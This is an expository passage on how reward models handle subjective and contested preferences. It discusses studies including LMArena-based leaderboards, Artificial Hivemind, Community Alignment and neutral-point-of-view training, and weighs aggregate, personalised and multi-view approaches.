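Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, tested reward models on votes from LMArena, a site where visitors compare answers from two language models. They kept 10,794 comparisons on creative and everyday requests that didn't call for technical accuracy. Creative writing and literature made up the largest group, at 18%. Two annotators re-examined 50 of these comparisons and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them, so few voters can have chosen an answer just because the other was unacceptable.

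The table compares each reward model's accuracy on these requests with its score on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests correctness.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Subjective requests |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8% | 62.1% |
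| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-RM-RB2 | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 64.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 59.0% | 62.3% |

The seven models' scores span 25 points on RewardBench 2 but less than nine on the subjective requests. The same three models score highest on both tests, so the two abilities overlap. Among the other four, a higher score on one test does not go with a higher score on the other, and the model that scores lowest on RewardBench 2 does slightly better than the other three on subjective requests.

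Jia and colleagues conclude that human preferences on subjective tasks split roughly 70:30, which would explain why no reward model passed 70%. This is plausible, but their data can't establish it. One visitor's vote doesn't show how many others would have voted the same way, and a reward model's accuracy shows only that the highest possible accuracy is at least that high. They also cite earlier findings that annotators agree on 70% to 80% of preference labels. By the formula above, a single ranking could then reach an accuracy of up to 82% to 89%. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the reward models rather than from disagreement among readers.

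Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) observed the splits directly in *Artificial Hivemind*. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 open-ended requests that people sent to chatbots. They collected 31,250 ratings and comparisons for a sample of the answers, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models, LLM judges and ordinary language models all matched human ratings less well where annotators' preferences differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

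Chance probably accounts for part of that gap. In a sample of 25 people, the share who prefer one answer varies by about 10 points either way when opinion is evenly divided, and by about four when 95% of people agree. Even a perfect model would therefore match the divided cases less closely. But the result also fits the Bradley-Terry calculation, since training that assumes one scale of quality does not reward a model for learning which answers will divide people.

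### Stating the reader's criteria

If readers disagree because they want different things, a reward model should do better when it knows what a particular reader wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,830 questions about the arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. For each question, the source dataset also includes the user's earlier questions and about five points that a good answer for that user would cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer meant to cover those points and another meant to avoid them.

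Without the user's list, most of the reward models picked the right answer 60% to 75% of the time, and the full range was 48.5% to 75.9%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72% to 76% depending on the subject. When it had the list, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

The high figure needs care because the model that judged the answers had also written them from the same list. It shows that the two answers differ clearly once a judge knows the criteria, not that another model could discover those criteria. The lower figures also need care, because general quality and style gave the reward models clues. People rated the chosen answers 4.9 or more out of 5 for helpfulness, against 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. A simple classifier that counted only words such as "the" and "of" could tell chosen from rejected answers 61% to 65% of the time.

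The criteria also mostly concern what the user needs to know. In one case, the user had a problem at work, and the criteria included how to talk to a supervisor about it. The rejected answer offered technical advice instead. Such a question is ambiguous until the user supplies the missing context, so the benchmark gives better evidence about ambiguity than about taste in prose or schools of history.

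Jia and colleagues tried criteria that were closer to taste. GPT-4o read each pair of answers and proposed reasons why someone might prefer either one. GPT-4.1 then had to pick the answer that the stated reasons favoured. In one of the two test sets, it succeeded 95.7% of the time when the reasons supported the visitor's actual vote and 89.3% when they supported the other answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 95.1% and 83.3%. Both judges could follow someone else's criteria, but they were still biased towards the popular preference. A small model that Jia and colleagues trained for the task did about equally well in both cases, at 97.0% and 97.5%.

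When this trained model ranked 12 language models, changing the criterion could reverse the order. DeepSeek-R1 came first for readers who wanted detailed analysis and last for those who wanted concise answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet held the opposite positions.

### Community Alignment

Readers can only express preferences among the answers they are shown. If every answer explains repeal with the same three causes, collecting more labels will not show that some historians would prefer an account based on class. Jiang and colleagues argue that language models often produce such uniform answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

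Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that description. They find that the metaphors don't fall into two clusters, and that much of the measured similarity comes from the answers sharing a prompt. Some similarity remains after they correct for this, and they leave open whether the effect is real. Their objections concern how alike the answers are and don't address the finding about reward models and divided readers. They also report that changing the prompt reliably makes a model's answers more diverse.

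Meta's Community Alignment dataset relies on a prompt of that kind. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, began with a nationally representative survey of 15,000 people across the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. For most requests, the answers varied along one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey: from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, or from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

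People within each country differed widely on both dimensions, but the countries differed little from one another. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests in English. Nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of the human scores. The main analysis excluded every case in which a participant chose a default answer from Llama 3.3. This removes some evidence that people were content with an ordinary answer, so the mismatch may be smaller in practice than 41% suggests.

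To get more varied candidates, Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". When the answers were sampled independently, as is usual, a set of four contained at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time, averaged across the models. Writing the answers together raised these figures to 60% and 53%, although the prompt didn't name any of the four values.

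The researchers then tested whether a model could learn each value from preference pairs. GPT-4o labelled the answers according to the value they were meant to teach, and the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on them, first by imitation and then with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers closer to the intended value than the original model's.

| Value to learn | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Answers written together, one model |
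|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Drawing on 21 models helped much less than asking one model for varied answers. The experiment shows that DPO can learn from the varied answers, but because GPT-4o both labelled the training data and scored the results, it doesn't show that religious readers would recognise their own values in what Llama wrote for them.

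The finished dataset has 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Each annotator chose among three answers written together and one default answer in the first round of a conversation, and among four answers written together in later rounds. Annotators were told to rely only on their own opinion and to ignore what the company or anyone else might value. This is the opposite of the usual practice, in which annotators apply a shared standard. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

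Several features of the study help separate the causes of disagreement. To catch carelessness, the researchers planted tests in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the request. For example, a prompt asking for a school essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. The researchers removed more than 350 annotators who failed these or other checks. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, enough to look for consistent tastes. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

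The dataset is weaker on contested public questions. For the prompts that many annotators shared, the researchers told Llama to avoid politics, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but then nobody else judged the same answers. The shared prompts, which best reveal disagreement, therefore leave out many of the questions people disagree on most. The samples also miss people who speak no English, because the instructions were in English.

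### Contested political and moral questions

People who disagree about abortion or gun control might still agree on whether an answer treats both sides fairly. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues at Google tested a version of this idea in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They built a dataset of 300 questions and answers on 89 topics that divide Americans, with each answer scored from 0 to 5 for neutrality. They adapted the standard from Wikipedia's policy on a neutral point of view, under which editors should describe disputes without taking part in them.

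Four people wrote the answers. They lived in Brazil, France and the United States and included an atheist, a Catholic, a Jew and a Muslim, though all were between 20 and 40. Each writer gathered sources, and some called relatives with opposite views to understand them better. Other writers then criticised the draft until they were satisfied, or dropped it if they still weren't after two rounds of revision. A first draft of three neutral answers took one to two hours. The writers also produced one-sided answers as negative examples, and found these faster and more enjoyable to write.

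One answer about the American drinking age, for example, included the question of why people who can vote, buy a gun and die for their country can't have a drink. It scored 0. Another answer, which weighed alcohol's effects on the developing brain against the other rights Americans gain at 18, scored 4.33.

Ten outside annotators and four experts rated the answers, with three to five people rating each one. Individual raters matched the final verdict of neutral or not neutral about 91% of the time, and their scores were typically about half a point from the average. The task is harder than these figures suggest, because 73% of the answers scored either at most 1 or at least 4, leaving fewer subtly slanted answers in between on which to test agreement. The figures also don't compare agreement between raters on opposite sides of an issue with agreement between raters on the same side. Still,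 the results support the idea that people can agree on fair treatment of a question that divides the public.

Hoffmann and colleagues used the data to train PaLM 2, an older Google model. They tested it on 1,190 new questions, some on the same 89 topics and some on 30 others. The table shows the results on the 89 topics. Each row adds a step to the one above.

| Method | Neutral | Has supporting details | Oversimplified |
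|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 alone | 39.7% | 56.4% | 36.6% |
| With an instruction to be neutral | 80.6% | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| After imitating the 132 best answers | 96.9% | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| After reinforcement learning on all 300 ratings | 99.0% | 84.9% | 8.3% |

The instruction doubled the share of neutral answers but made the answers less detailed. Imitation restored the detail, and reinforcement learning added much more. The results on the 30 new topics were about the same, which suggests that the model had learned a general way of handling disputes and not just the content of the 89 it was trained on. But all of these scores came from automatic raters. The neutrality rater, a prompted Gemini 1.5, disagreed with the human verdict on 5% of the original answers, so the last two-point gain in neutrality means little. The automatic raters also rewarded supporting details without checking that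 they were true, and Hoffmann and colleagues report that the trained model still invented some.

People disagree about what neutrality means. Wikipedia gives views weight according to their support in reliable sources. Hoffmann and colleagues chose not to rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones, so a widespread moral conviction can carry as much weight as a peer-reviewed study. That suits euthanasia, where the dispute is mainly moral. It suits the minimum wage less well, since part of that dispute is about how many jobs a higher wage would eliminate. The researchers also left out topics on which scientists agree and topics that involve questioning a group's dignity. Someone has to decide which topics to exclude before raters can judge whether an answer is fair.

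### One ranking, many models or several views

A developer can respond to disagreement by training a model to follow one aggregate preference, giving different groups or people their own models, or training a model to present several defensible views. None of these studies compares all three approaches on the same questions.

An aggregate preference works best when disagreement is mostly noise, or when everyone should receive the same answer. Averaging cancels out careless labels, and a developer has only one model to test. An aggregate can also protect standards that shouldn't depend on the reader. For example, supporters and critics of Peel should both get an accurate account of what the 1846 Act did, with no invented quotations.

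Readers who are regularly in the minority are served worst. Suppose the same 30% of readers, perhaps the religious ones, disagree with the rest on every pair. A reward model that scores the majority's choice higher on 80% of pairs has an overall accuracy of 62% and matches the minority 20% of the time. A model that always scores the majority's choice higher reaches 70% overall and never matches the minority. The more accurate model serves the minority worse, so higher accuracy does not guarantee less social bias. Developers can check for this by reporting accuracy separately for each group, which requires data that includes annotators' backgrounds, as Community Alignment does.

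An aggregate can also hide preferences that nearly everyone has. Imagine a history department with three schools of equal size, judging an economic, a political and a cultural essay on repeal. The schools rank them as follows:

- economic, political, cultural
- political, cultural, economic
- cultural, economic, political

Two-thirds of the department prefer the economic essay to the political one, two-thirds prefer the political to the cultural, and two-thirds prefer the cultural to the economic. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three essays the same reward, as if nobody had a preference.

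Separate models avoid forcing these readers onto one scale. The case for them is strongest in matters of taste, where the popularity of long answers is no reason to give them to a reader who wants short ones. But the results with stated criteria suggest that a developer may not need to train a new model for every reader, since one reward model that accepts written criteria could serve many people, provided they can say what they want.

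Users often can't say what they want from an answer, and inferring it has proved difficult. When Ma and colleagues gave reward models a user's earlier questions, accuracy usually fell. A separate model that turned this history into a list of likely criteria recovered the loss and often produced a small gain. In another test, they trained four personalisation methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model without any user history beat all four in every subject. The personalised methods were at a disadvantage, however, because they normally learn from several questions per user and had only one here. Sorting people into groups requires less data from each person, but the obvious groups may not match differences in preference. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, most of the variation was within countries, so a separate model for each country would not capture it.

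Personal models also risk showing readers only the views they already hold on questions of value. A student who favours protectionism could receive only protectionist accounts of the Corn Laws. She might never read an argument that would change her mind, even though the model predicted her preferences well.

Presenting several views addresses that risk directly. A model asked whether Peel was right to split his party could set out what a leader owes to the members who elected him, what he owes to the country, and which facts would matter to each side. Readers who disagree about Peel could all use the answer and, judging by the neutrality ratings, could largely agree on whether it was fair. A developer could then train on preference pairs in which annotators judge which answer better represents a dispute, without having to settle it.

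But the format doesn't suit every task. A model can't write the opening paragraph of a popular history in three styles at once, and a tenant who asks whether to accept a settlement eventually needs a recommendation. Short answers that cover several positions can also become flat lists that a historian would reject. Even on contested topics, some users have good reason to want one side. One of Hoffmann and colleagues' test questions came from an imaginary user who opposed online anonymity and wanted arguments against it. PaLM 2 originally gave five. After learning to imitate the neutral answers, it gave arguments on both sides. The new answer counts as more neutral, but it would be less useful to a student who had to argue against anonymity in a debate.
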